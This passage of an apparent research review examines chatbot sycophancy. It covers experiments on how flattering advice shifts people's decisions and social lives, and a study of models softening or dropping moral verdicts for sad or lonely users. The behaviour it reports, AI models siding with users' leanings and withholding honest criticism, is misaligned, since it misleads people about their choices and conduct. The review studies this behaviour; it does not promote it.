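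Ordinary chatbots can also combine approval with practical suggestions, but the two in the live chat were instructed not to propose any action, such as apologizing, unless the user asked about it. An ordinary chatbot might tell the woman that she was entitled to a small party and then suggest that she call her brother. These experiments could not show whether people would follow such a suggestion after hearing that they had done nothing wrong.

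## Chatbot advice across thirty economic and social decisions

Everyone in Cheng and colleagues' experiments received advice, so the experiments could not show how much of the difference in repair intention came from the chatbot's approval. Conlon and Schwardmann included a comparison condition with no chat, and they measured choices rather than opinions or intentions. Most of those choices could affect somebody's pay. In March 2026, 1,510 US adults each made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of thirty. Together they had about 10,000 conversations with chatbots.

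Conlon and Schwardmann took the tasks from Enke and colleagues (2025), so they could not choose tasks to suit a hypothesis. Seven tasks have a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Answers to the others depend partly on people's tastes, values or expectations. For example, participants decided what they would pay for two bags of coffee, how to split $1,000 between savings and shares, and how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser.

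### From a leaning to a choice

One task was a version of the dictator game, a standard experiment on generosity. A participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The researchers double whatever she sends, but there is a 10% chance that the money is lost, so the stranger receives an average of $1.80 for each dollar sent.

Suppose a participant named Nadia reads these rules and answers two questions to show that she has understood them. She then has to indicate whether she is leaning towards sending little or nothing, or towards sending a substantial amount. She picks the substantial amount. What happens next depends on chance:

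- With no chat, she goes straight to her decision.
- With the ordinary chatbot, she talks for two and a half to four minutes with one of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, which has instructions to be friendly and concise.
- With the more sycophantic chatbot, everything is the same except for one added instruction, to help her feel confident in her leaning and her reasons for it.

The chatbot receives only Nadia's messages. The software drafts an opening message that describes the game and states her leaning. She can edit it before sending, though participants edited only 14% of messages. The chatbot might support her leaning by pointing out that doubling makes her gift worth more to the stranger than it costs her. It might also mention a reason against it, that the money could get lost. Nadia then chooses an amount, rates her certainty and guesses what other people chose. She faces each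 of the three conditions three or four times over her ten tasks.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether chatting made choices converge or diverge by comparing people who had leaned opposite ways. They took the average choice of those who had leaned towards the higher option, such as sending more, and subtracted the average choice of those who had leaned towards the lower one. If this gap is smaller with a chat than without, the chat made choices converge.

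### A sycophantic chatbot that narrowed the gap

The researchers listed 201 considerations across the thirty tasks and had a language model mark which ones the chatbot raised in each conversation. On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, and the rest opposed it. In all thirty tasks, it agreed more than it disagreed and flattered more than it criticized. Research assistants who checked 160 of the conversations agreed with the language model on 79% of the considerations and with each other on 73%.

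People nevertheless moved away from their initial leanings after talking to it. The table shows effects relative to no chat, in standard deviations, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome in Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Considerations that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Choices of people who leaned towards the higher option | −0.11 | −0.01 |
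| Choices of people who leaned towards the lower option | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Gap between the two groups' choices | −0.22 (−0.28 to −0.15) | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Gap in confidence that the higher side was right | −0.07 (−0.14 to 0.00) | +0.12 (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Size of errors in the seven tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 (−0.20 to −0.04) | −0.10 (−0.18 to −0.02) |
| Certainty about the final choice in the other tasks | +0.13 (0.09 to 0.17) | +0.20 (0.16 to 0.24) |

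Without a chat, the two groups' choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by about a fifth. If the standard deviation in the dictator game were $1, the gap between people who leaned more generous and those who leaned less generous would shrink from $1.03 to $0.81.

The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the thirty tasks and were at least marginally significant in ten. Only the coffee task showed marginally significant divergence, and about one such result in thirty tasks would be expected by chance. The carbon offset task had misleading button labels, but excluding it made the convergence slightly larger.

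About a third of the 0.22 standard deviation convergence depends on how Conlon and Schwardmann scored three tasks that had only two options, such as whether to cooperate with a partner. A person who leans towards cooperating and then cooperates is already at the end of the scale, so any change of mind, even a random one, narrows the gap. When they replaced these choices with people's certainty that an option was right, the convergence fell to 0.14 standard deviations, which is still clearly different from zero (interval 0.07 to 0.21).

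Random changes of mind could also pull choices towards the middle in the other tasks. But they would not have reduced errors in the tasks with a correct answer, and the ordinary chatbot did reduce them. Outside the three two-option tasks, the effect was not significantly related to how close people's choices were to the end of the scale.

Alternatively, people may have converged because a conversation gave them three more minutes to think. The researchers found no link between chat length and convergence, but chat lengths varied too little for this to be a strong test. The more sycophantic chats are stronger evidence against this explanation, because they lasted just as long but produced almost no convergence. Extra thinking time might still have encouraged convergence in both conditions, with the added flattery cancelling that effect in the more sycophantic one.

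### What more flattery changed

The more sycophantic chatbot gave more than three supporting considerations for every opposing one. This largely removed the convergence in participants' choices, so sycophancy did affect them. But their choices did not diverge significantly relative to no chat (p = 0.34), and the interval makes a divergence of more than about 0.04 standard deviations unlikely.

After most decisions, participants rated how sure they were that the right choice was above a fixed threshold, such as $1.50 in the dictator game, rather than below it. With the more sycophantic chatbot, people who leaned towards the higher option became surer that the right choice was above the threshold, and people who leaned towards the lower option became surer that it was below. Both groups still made about the same choices as they would have made alone.

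The effect on errors was also less reliable than the table suggests. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and between tasks, the more sycophantic chatbot reduced errors by only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, while the reduction with the ordinary chatbot stayed at 0.12. Certainty still rose at least as much with the more sycophantic chatbot as with the ordinary one. Examples that fitted people's guesses had a similar effect in Batista and Griffiths's number game.

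The added instruction had different effects on the two underlying models. With GPT-4o, choices still converged by 0.09 standard deviations. With the newer GPT-5.2, the estimate was a divergence of 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. A more forceful instruction might have driven choices apart.

### What experts had predicted

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the result. They described the thirty tasks and a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, and 84.7% of the experts correctly expected it to be sycophantic. Most (82.3%) predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would make choices diverge, and only 10% predicted convergence at least as large as Conlon and Schwardmann found. Predictions were no better among senior academics than junior ones, or among economists than computer scientists.

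In the experiment, more sycophancy produced less convergence. Some experts had predicted convergence because they expected sycophancy to backfire, perhaps because obvious flattery would make people rethink their position. Just 2.4% of the experts predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would bring choices together and that sycophancy itself would push them apart.

The experts were mostly wrong about the direction, but many expected only a small effect. The 110 who went on to make predictions for individual tasks expected an average divergence of 0.08 standard deviations, with the largest divergence, 0.13, in moral tasks.

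### Whether commercial chatbots are more sycophantic

The convergence might not occur outside the experiment if chatbots on the market resembled the more sycophantic version. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore sent the experiment's standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. They included those behind the leading chat products of September 2026, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

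Every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About 74% of the models were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the version told to build the user's confidence. Among models released since 2024, sycophancy fell by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.77).

This comparison used each model's first reply to a single message, so it leaves out the effect of memory, which made most of the models in the Penn State study more agreeable. The result still shows that companies have not been making each new model more sycophantic than the last, at least in first replies to questions about decisions.

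The instructions given to the models seem to have mattered little. All the models had the same instructions as the ordinary chatbot, including a request for short replies and a sentence saying that the user was taking part in a study. Knowing about the study might make a model behave better, but when the researchers removed that sentence for GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, the share of supporting considerations went from 64.3% to 62.0%. When they removed the request for short replies, the replies doubled in length and the share was 62.3%.

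### Whether people want more flattery

Participants in this experiment did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. If users did prefer sycophancy, companies might still make chatbots more sycophantic. On scales from 1 to 5, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, though this difference was only marginally significant. All three differences are tiny, and the choice of model mattered more. People who got the newer GPT-5.2 rated it more useful and enjoyable than people who got GPT-4o rated theirs, and they were 5 to 6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again.

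These results seem to conflict with the experiments of Rathje and colleagues and of Cheng and colleagues, in which people preferred chatbots that sided with them. Those experiments compared agreement with challenge or disapproval, whereas this one compared a moderately sycophantic chatbot with a very sycophantic one. People may like being supported but gain nothing from more support, which would also fit the ratings in Naveed and Fain's study.

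The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.20 standard deviations both when people wanted to discuss the task and when they did not. The researchers tested this because people might also choose to consult chatbots on the decisions where advice does the most harm. Before most tasks, they asked participants whether they would rather discuss that task or a later one, and acted on the answers of a random 1%. Participants were more interested in getting advice on complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and less interested in getting it on moral ones.

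### A model of users who allow for the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann explain their findings with a model in which users expect some flattery and discount it. The theory of misplaced certainty instead assumes that users take a slanted adviser's evidence at face value.

In the model, the chatbot has an honest estimate of the right choice and shifts it towards the user's leaning:

message to a user who leans high = honest estimate + slant

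message to a user who leans low = honest estimate − slant

Each user removes the slant she expects and then moves part of the way towards what is left. If w is the weight she gives to the chatbot, the gap between two users who lean opposite ways changes by:

change in gap = w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

One of the real tasks was to forecast a company's earnings from a formula, and the correct answer was $84,000. Suppose Maya starts at $94,000 and Tom at $74,000, so they are $20,000 apart. The chatbot's honest estimate is $84,000, its slant is $6,000, and each of them gives it a weight of 0.25. Maya gets a message of $90,000 and Tom gets one of $78,000. The outcome depends on how much slant they expect:

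| Invented case | Slant | Slant users expect | Maya's new forecast | Tom's new forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users know the usual slant | $6,000 | $6,000 | $91,500 | $76,500 | $15,000 |
| The chatbot flatters more than usual | $16,000 | $6,000 | $94,000 | $74,000 | $20,000 |
| Users expect no slant | $6,000 | $0 | $93,000 | $75,000 | $18,000 |

In the top row, Maya and Tom both work out that the honest estimate is $84,000, so the flattery does no harm. In the middle row, the chatbot is more sycophantic than they are used to, and each mistakes the extra $10,000 of bias for evidence. This removes all the convergence, much as the added instruction did in the experiment.

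The bottom row shows that people can converge even if they do not discount the chatbot's slant at all. The chatbot's message to Maya is inflated but still lower than her own forecast, so she lowers her forecast. Convergence alone is therefore weak evidence that people discount sycophancy. It may show only that ordinary chatbots are not sycophantic enough to agree with users completely, just as the chatbots that pander to people's politics still pull them towards the centre.

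### Testing the model

The model assumes that chatbots convey useful information despite their slant. The fall in errors and the content of the conversations both support this. Among people who talked to the ordinary chatbot, convergence was about 0.12 standard deviations lower when the share of supporting considerations was 10 percentage points higher, and about 0.09 standard deviations higher for each additional checkable fact the chatbot gave. In tasks with a correct answer, choices were also much closer together when the chatbot had mentioned a number near that answer.

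These are correlations, and a determined user can steer a conversation towards arguments they like. However, no participant had influenced the chatbot's replies to the standard opening messages, and those replies also predicted how much choices converged in each task. Of the three aspects of sycophancy compared, the balance of considerations predicted choices best and flattery least. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment likewise suggested that one-sided facts affect political attitudes more than praise does.

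The researchers found little support for two other explanations. One was that people had simply overlooked the arguments against their leaning. In that case, opposing considerations might have had more influence than supporting ones, but they did not. The other was that flattery makes criticism easier to accept, but opposing considerations had about the same relationship with choices however many supporting ones came with them.

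The evidence that users discount sycophancy comes mainly from comparing frequent and infrequent users of AI. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI tools at least weekly and by 0.10 among everyone else (p = 0.02 for the difference). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that infrequent users are more naive about the sycophancy.

Frequent users may instead give more weight to what chatbots write, an explanation that fits the same data at least as well. In the formula, each unit of extra slant widens the gap by 2 × w, regardless of how much slant people expect. If the two groups differed only in how much slant they expected, the more sycophantic chatbot should have widened the gap equally in both. But going from the ordinary to the more sycophantic chatbot widened it by about 0.23 standard deviations among frequent users and 0.06 among the rest.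 These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that frequent users responded more to both the information and the flattery. Frequent users also found the conversations considerably more useful.

Two other results provide little support for the discounting explanation. Participants who named sycophancy or flattery as a major concern about AI did not converge more than others. Neither chatbot's effect changed significantly between participants' first five tasks and their last five, so there is no clear sign that they learned to discount the extra flattery. This would have been hard to learn, because the two chatbots alternated at random and nobody told participants which was which.

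If companies made all chatbots more sycophantic, users might learn the new slant and correct for it, in which case their choices would end up where they are now. Otherwise, the convergence would disappear and might turn into divergence. An hour-long experiment cannot show which would happen.

### Cooperation with strangers

People who lean opposite ways can converge without cooperating or compromising. Nadia's choice moves closer to the average choice of people she never meets, and nobody has to give up anything to reach an agreement. Two of the thirty tasks resemble cooperation or compromise more, because each person's payoff depends on what others do.

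In the public goods game, three people each have $3 and secretly decide how much to put into a shared fund. The researchers multiply the fund by 1.2 and divide it equally, so a person who puts in $1 gets 40 cents of it back. If all three put in everything, each ends up with $3.60, but each can earn more by keeping their own money and still taking a share of what the others put in.

The prisoner's dilemma has the same conflict. Two partners get $4 each if both cooperate and $2 each if both refuse. If only one refuses, that person gets $8 and the other gets $1, so each partner earns more by refusing, whatever the other does.

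In both games, a chatbot that explains the payoffs accurately gives people a reason not to cooperate, but it can also argue for cooperation. In one example, a participant in the public goods game who leaned towards contributing little talked to the ordinary chatbot, which warned that the fund would shrink if everyone thought that way and suggested contributing 40 to 50%. It also calculated the 40-cent return and acknowledged that giving nothing would earn the participant the most. The participant contributed $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning told the more sycophantic chatbot about having been let down by people before. The chatbot called this experience a valuable guide and said keeping the money was reasonable, and the participant contributed nothing.

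Conlon and Schwardmann chose these conversations as illustrations, and the two people might have made the same choices without a chat. On average, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.12 standard deviations across the four tasks in which payoffs depended on other people's choices (interval from 0.34 narrower to 0.10 wider). Across the eight tasks with a moral side, which include both games, it narrowed the gap by 0.07 (interval from 0.21 narrower to 0.07 wider). Neither result differs significantly from zero or from the result for the remaining tasks.

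In the moral tasks, people who leaned towards the lower option chose about 0.10 standard deviations higher after an ordinary chat, while those who leaned towards the higher option hardly changed. The higher option was usually the more generous or honest one, so this might be a small move towards generosity, but the change was only marginally significant. About 500 people played each game, divided among the three conditions, so an estimate for a single game would have a margin of error of roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

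Even clear convergence in the public goods game would not necessarily mean more cooperation. If one player contributes $2 rather than $3 and another contributes $1 rather than nothing, their choices have converged, but they still contribute $3 in total.

People's guesses about how others had chosen also converged after an ordinary chat, by 0.11 standard deviations once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. This could affect cooperation, since people who expect others to contribute may be more willing to contribute themselves. The experiment did not test whether the change in expectations affected contributions.

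### Politics, quarrels and longer use

Most participants had formed their leaning a minute or two before the chat, on a question they had probably never considered. Few of the tasks touched on a person's identity, and none involved somebody the participant knew. Conlon and Schwardmann's own model implies that this matters, because the weight a user gives to the chatbot depends on how unsure she is to begin with:

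w = user's uncertainty / (user's uncertainty + chatbot's error + variation in its slant)

Each quantity is a variance. Someone who has held a firm view on abortion for twenty years has little uncertainty, so w is close to zero and the chatbot hardly moves her in either direction. This is consistent with the gun control experiment, where the uninstructed chatbot had no clear effect.

Personal quarrels also break the model's assumption that the chatbot has the same honest estimate for both users. Maya and Tom converge because of that shared estimate. In the experiment, people on either side of a decision gave the chatbot much the same description of the task, usually one the researchers had written. Two people in a quarrel give it different accounts, and each leaves things out. Even a chatbot with no slant could then tell each of them that the other was at fault, and neither could correct for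 this by discounting flattery.

Payment may also have made participants more interested in accuracy than in reassurance. Twenty-four of the thirty tasks could affect somebody's earnings, and people whose conversations ranked in the top half for being engaged and on topic earned an extra 25 cents. Someone who consults a chatbot after a fight with a partner may mainly want comfort. They may also talk for much longer than three minutes, or return every evening for a month.

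## Weeks of advice and companionship from a chatbot

Several research teams have followed chatbot users for longer, from two weeks to a year. They measured whom people would turn to for advice, how satisfied they were with their social lives and how much time they spent with others. None of the teams measured compromise directly, but all three outcomes could affect it, because people usually settle quarrels by talking to each other.

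### The support people want and the support they get

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five main studies between January and April 2026. They first asked 228 people to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on, and then to rate how important various kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI system. People wanted understanding and care (d = 0.77) and validation and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64) much more from someone close than from an AI system. They wanted practical advice and new perspectives about equally from both.

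In the next study, 391 people discussed such a situation with a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot was better at providing the kinds of support that people mainly want from friends and family. It also left participants more certain about what to do (d = 0.39), but they did not find its advice significantly more informative (d = 0.07).

### Three weeks of personal advice

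In the longest study, 1,364 people used a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks, each on a topic they picked from a list of 16. The researchers chose topics in which someone had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help somebody or neglecting sleep. Uncritical support could do harm in such cases, so the study probably shows larger differences between the chatbots than everyday use would. But the chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations, which may have made them less agreeable than commercial ones.

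The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one.

| Outcome in Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic against neutral | Size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between willingness to seek advice from close friends and family and from the chatbot | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale | 0.20 |
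| Gap between feeling understood by people and by the chatbot | 0.13 against 0.56 points | 0.25 |
| Time spent with others | no significant difference | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | no significant difference | −0.08 |
| Intellectual humility (accepting that one's views may be wrong) | no significant difference | 0.01 |

The significant effects are small. With roughly 340 people per group, the nonsignificant results are also compatible with small effects, up to about 0.15 in either direction.

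Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that users became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the sycophantic chatbot as from people close to them. The difference from the neutral group appeared early and then stayed about the same, rather than growing gradually as "became" suggests. The survey before the study asked about AI chatbots in general, while the weekly surveys asked about the assigned chatbot, so the answers do not show how far anyone moved from their starting point. Of the feelings people reported after each conversation, only the sense of being understood by the chatbot grew over the three weeks.

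The drop in satisfaction is harder to interpret because it is relative only to the neutral chatbot. Satisfaction ratings came from surveys between the first and last, which the group without a chatbot didn't complete, so that group can't serve as a comparison. The sycophantic chatbot may have made people less satisfied with their social lives, or the neutral one may have made them more satisfied, perhaps by suggesting how a sister or colleague saw things. Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, though the researchers had listed it in advance.

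Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people compare how well their friends understand them with how well the chatbot does, and that friends now compare less favorably than before. In a statistical analysis, the narrower gap in feeling understood accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But the researchers only randomized which chatbot people used, so something else could link feeling understood to satisfaction. For example, a woman who has had a bad week with her friends may give low ratings both to her social life and to how well those friends understand her, regardless of what the chatbot did.

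An analysis of the conversations found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other two chatbots' advice. Its users also reported stronger intentions to act on it. Together, these effects could make people less accommodating in a dispute, even if their humility and their view of other people stayed the same.

### From feeling understood to fewer compromises

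Suppose Leila's brother borrows her car, returns it with a dent and refuses to pay. She would normally talk it over with her friend Marta. Instead she tells a sycophantic chatbot and immediately feels understood. Marta would ask awkward questions, such as whether the dent was already there, and Leila might now find them more tiresome. If getting people to understand her comes to feel like hard work, she may take fewer disputes to them and so hear fewer of the objections that lead to a compromise.

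Ibrahim and colleagues tested part of this sequence in a separate study. They asked 592 people to name the person they would normally go to for advice about a situation, discuss the situation once with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot, and then predict how a conversation with that person would go.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The chatbot makes Leila feel understood | Measured in randomized experiments |
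| She expects that Marta will take more effort to understand her | Measured after one conversation (d = 0.18, p = 0.03) |
| She feels that she has already talked about it enough | Measured after one conversation (d = 0.26, p = 0.002) |
| She does not raise it with Marta, or with her brother | Inferred |
| She hears less of the other side and is less likely to compromise | Inferred |

The effort result reflects how much effort people expected a conversation to take before they had it. Nobody checked whether they then avoided the conversation, or whether it was as hard as they had feared. The three-week study found no change in time spent with others, which is evidence against general withdrawal, but people may still have avoided particular subjects. Leila, for example, could spend just as many evenings with Marta and never mention the car.

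The person in these questions was also a confidant, such as a friend, partner or relative, and not necessarily the other party to a dispute. The study is therefore better evidence of whether Leila will consult Marta than of whether she will negotiate with her brother. Losing Marta's advice would make a compromise less likely only if Marta would have challenged her, and many friends take our side too. The follow-up with 1,099 people found that a single sycophantic conversation did not increase blame for the other person, so Leila may be no angrier with her brother than she would have been after a neutral chat.

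A chatbot's support can also lead people into a confrontation rather than keep them out of it. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) reports young American adults' accounts of using chatbots to cope with emotions. One man said that getting ChatGPT's agreement before confronting somebody made him more confident, and that he would tell the other person they could ask the chatbot too. Another participant researched her medication with a chatbot and later stopped taking it, and her doctor did not know how she had reached the decision. Neither case is good for compromise, since he arrived with his mind made up and she left her doctor out, but only hers resembles the proposed path. A few interviews cannot show how common either pattern is.

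### Choosing between three chatbots

In the last of the five studies, 500 people had a short conversation about their own situation with each of the three chatbots, labelled only as models A, B and C. The sycophantic chatbot was the one that 54.6% would most want to continue with, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The published test statistic implies that the other two chatbots got about 25% and 20%.

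People who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging one more often thought it gave the most objective advice. So people could tell the chatbots apart to some extent, and many put ease and understanding ahead of objectivity.

Each conversation lasted only three turns, which may favour a chatbot that is pleasant from the start over one whose objections prove useful later. The result is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people did not want extra flattery, because the alternatives here were a chatbot that offered no validation and one that argued back.

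### A month of talking about personal matters

Ordinary chatbots that nobody has told to flatter can also shift people's preferences. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day experiment run with OpenAI. The 981 people in the analysis had agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the experiment, participants answered separate questions about whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with AI and with a human.

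| Assigned topic in Shi and colleagues | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Compared with non-personal conversations, personal ones significantly raised the preference for AI and lowered the preference for humans. Open-ended conversations raised the preference for AI but did not significantly change the preference for humans. Even after a month of personal conversations, far more people would choose a human than AI.

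At the start, 31.6% of one group and 20.2% of another were already willing to choose AI, a larger difference than random assignment would normally produce. This is possibly because fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled reached the final analysis. Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial answer, which helps, but they could not adjust for every difference among the remaining participants. The study also had no group that went without the chatbot.

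The evidence that validation caused the shift is only correlational. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer AI afterwards, with the odds about doubling for each standard deviation of validation. But people who shared more problems and sought more support were also more likely to prefer AI. The shift could therefore have led to more validation, because people who are starting to like a chatbot will tell it more about their troubles, giving it more feelings to validate.

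In two shorter experiments by the same team, 944 participants spent five minutes describing an emotional experience, either to a chatbot or to a stranger instructed to be supportive. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Participants were randomly assigned, so the conversation caused the difference, at least in the answers they gave a few minutes later.

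People also found the strangers much less judgmental than they had expected (d = 1.02 for the change). If Leila avoids people because she expects them to judge her, she will not find out that she was wrong. But the strangers had been told to be kind and, unlike her brother, had no stake in what they heard.

### Companion apps

Some chatbots are designed for companionship rather than advice. Replika offers each user an artificial friend or partner, and Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including romantic partners and therapists. If chatbots crowd out human contact, users of these apps are an obvious group to study.

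In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, relationships or social health, a scale that covers feelings of belonging and satisfaction with shared activities. A simple comparison of two groups this size would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the study could easily have missed an effect as small as those in the three-week advice study.

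The researchers did find that people with a stronger desire for social contact tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that those who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger impact on their relationships with family and friends. These are correlations within the Replika group. The impact score measured only how far a person's rating was from the midpoint of a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful, so a user who thought Replika had helped a great deal scored the same as one who thought it had done great harm.

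*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covered a much longer period. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439 (37.1%) responded, mainly because most of the others had left the website they were recruited from. Heavier users and happier people were less likely to return, so the second sample was unrepresentative.

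Among people who returned for the second survey, those who had used chatbots intensively in the first tended to use them more for companionship a year later, even after adjusting for their initial companionship use. People who reported heavier use in the second survey also tended to spend less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others tended to have lower well-being. Both links are weak. A person one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation less of that time was associated with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations.

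The survey also cannot establish which came first, because Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person time only in the second survey and could not see whether it had fallen. Users who lost touch with friends during the year may have turned to a chatbot as a result. The amount of chatbot use people reported in the first survey did not directly predict their well-being a year later, once the researchers accounted for initial well-being and later use.

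Relationships with chatbots may form too quickly for a year-long survey to capture. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of companion apps talk to a generic chatbot once a week. From the third week, the participants' views of it began to resemble their views of their own companions. The finding may not apply to people without AI companions, such as someone who opens a chatbot to ask about a dented car.

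### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots affect people's social lives by having people stop using them. They recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week, and randomly assigned 306 to stop for two weeks and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked for ChatGPT messages sent from any device.

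Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. This group also reported more frequent in-person interactions (0.18) and more social support (0.10). Satisfaction with social interactions rose by 0.14, but that result was not quite statistically significant. General well-being and working time did not detectably change.

These results come from a randomized trial, but participants knew which group they were in. Someone who has just been paid to give up AI may notice, or report, more time with friends. Dropout was also uneven, with 14% of the two-week group failing to complete the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues obtained similar estimates when they reweighted the data to account for this. About 81% of those who finished the two-week version had complied fully.

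Flattery probably does not explain most of the effect. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Only 7.7% of participants' written comments mentioned turning to people instead of a chatbot, such as asking family members for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues, and 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

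The increase in social contact is compatible with the three-week advice study's finding that sycophancy made no difference to time spent with others. That study compared two chatbots, whereas this one compared having AI with not having it. If a neutral chatbot replaces as many conversations as a sycophantic one, time spent with others will be the same in both groups, however many conversations the chatbots replace.

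Among the 442 people who answered two weeks after the trial, those who had given up AI for longer were still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also reported using AI less, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference between the groups. The researchers did not ask whether the extra time with people had led participants to argue more or to settle more disagreements.

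### Softer criticism for lonely and distressed users

People often turn to a chatbot when they feel bad, and their mood can change its answers. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. Each model first evaluated the narrator as a third party, then received the same post as a message from the user. Comparing each model's response with its own earlier verdict avoids the dispute over whether Reddit commenters are a fair human standard.

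In one post, a juror recognizes the defendant as someone who was unpleasant at college, hides the connection and pushes the jury to convict. A model given the story as an outside judge called the conduct "highly unethical". When the user was the juror, the model suggested that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. When it also had a note that the user had been feeling sad, it replied that having feelings about the outcome was natural.

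After finding the narrator in the wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped that verdict in its reply to the user in 28% of cases and Llama 3.3 did so in 46%, with the other models in between. The reverse change was much rarer. The instructions may explain part of this difference, since the researchers explicitly asked for an evaluation only in the third-party version.

The effect of emotion is easier to isolate, because only the note about the user's mood changed. Describing the user as lonely raised the rate of dropped verdicts by an average of 12.9 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for distressed and 7.8 for joyful. Any mention of feelings therefore seems to soften criticism, and loneliness does so somewhat more than most. The increase was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 17 to 25 points depending on the emotion. Claude's rate changed little when the mood appeared in a background note, but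 rose by 16 points when users wrote that they were distressed.

When responding to 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, the models seldom switched from disagreeing to agreeing because of a user's negative mood. More often, they stopped taking a position. GPT-4o did this 63 points more often when it had a note that the user was angry, though that figure rests on only about 38 posts with which it had originally disagreed. Evasive replies can still matter in a quarrel because, as Cheng and colleagues noted, people often take a neutral answer about their own conduct as approval.

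Li and colleagues tested only models, so they could not show that lonely users become less willing to compromise. Their tests also covered only a single reply, and comfort may be the right first response to someone in distress if the criticism comes later. In the three-week advice study, the effects on the main outcomes were no larger for people with weaker social networks. But each chatbot in that study had the same instructions for every user. A commercial chatbot may be less critical of users it identifies as lonely than of others, and a trial with fixed instructions would tend to miss the effects of that difference.

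## Chatbots that speak for opponents or draft shared positions

Researchers have also tried to use chatbots to bring people together. In some experiments, the chatbot plays a member of the other party. In others, it collects a group's opinions and drafts a statement that everyone might accept.

### Five minutes with a simulated opponent

Friendly contact between hostile groups can reduce prejudice, but many people avoid it. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly Americans avoid the other party. In the study, 608 people chose repeatedly between a three-minute conversation about immigration with an opponent and a period of reflecting on their own death. Software adjusted the length of the reflection until the two options seemed equally bad. On average, that point came at 9.7 minutes of reflection when the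 opponent was a person and 5.1 minutes when it was a chatbot playing one.

The team then tested whether such a chatbot makes people feel warmer towards the other party. In one experiment, 679 Democrats spent ten minutes questioning a simulated Republican about environmental policy, debating cats versus dogs with a chatbot, or playing Space Invaders. Afterwards, those who had questioned the simulated Republican rated their warmth towards Republicans at 29 out of 100, compared with 17 in each of the other groups (d of about 0.6).

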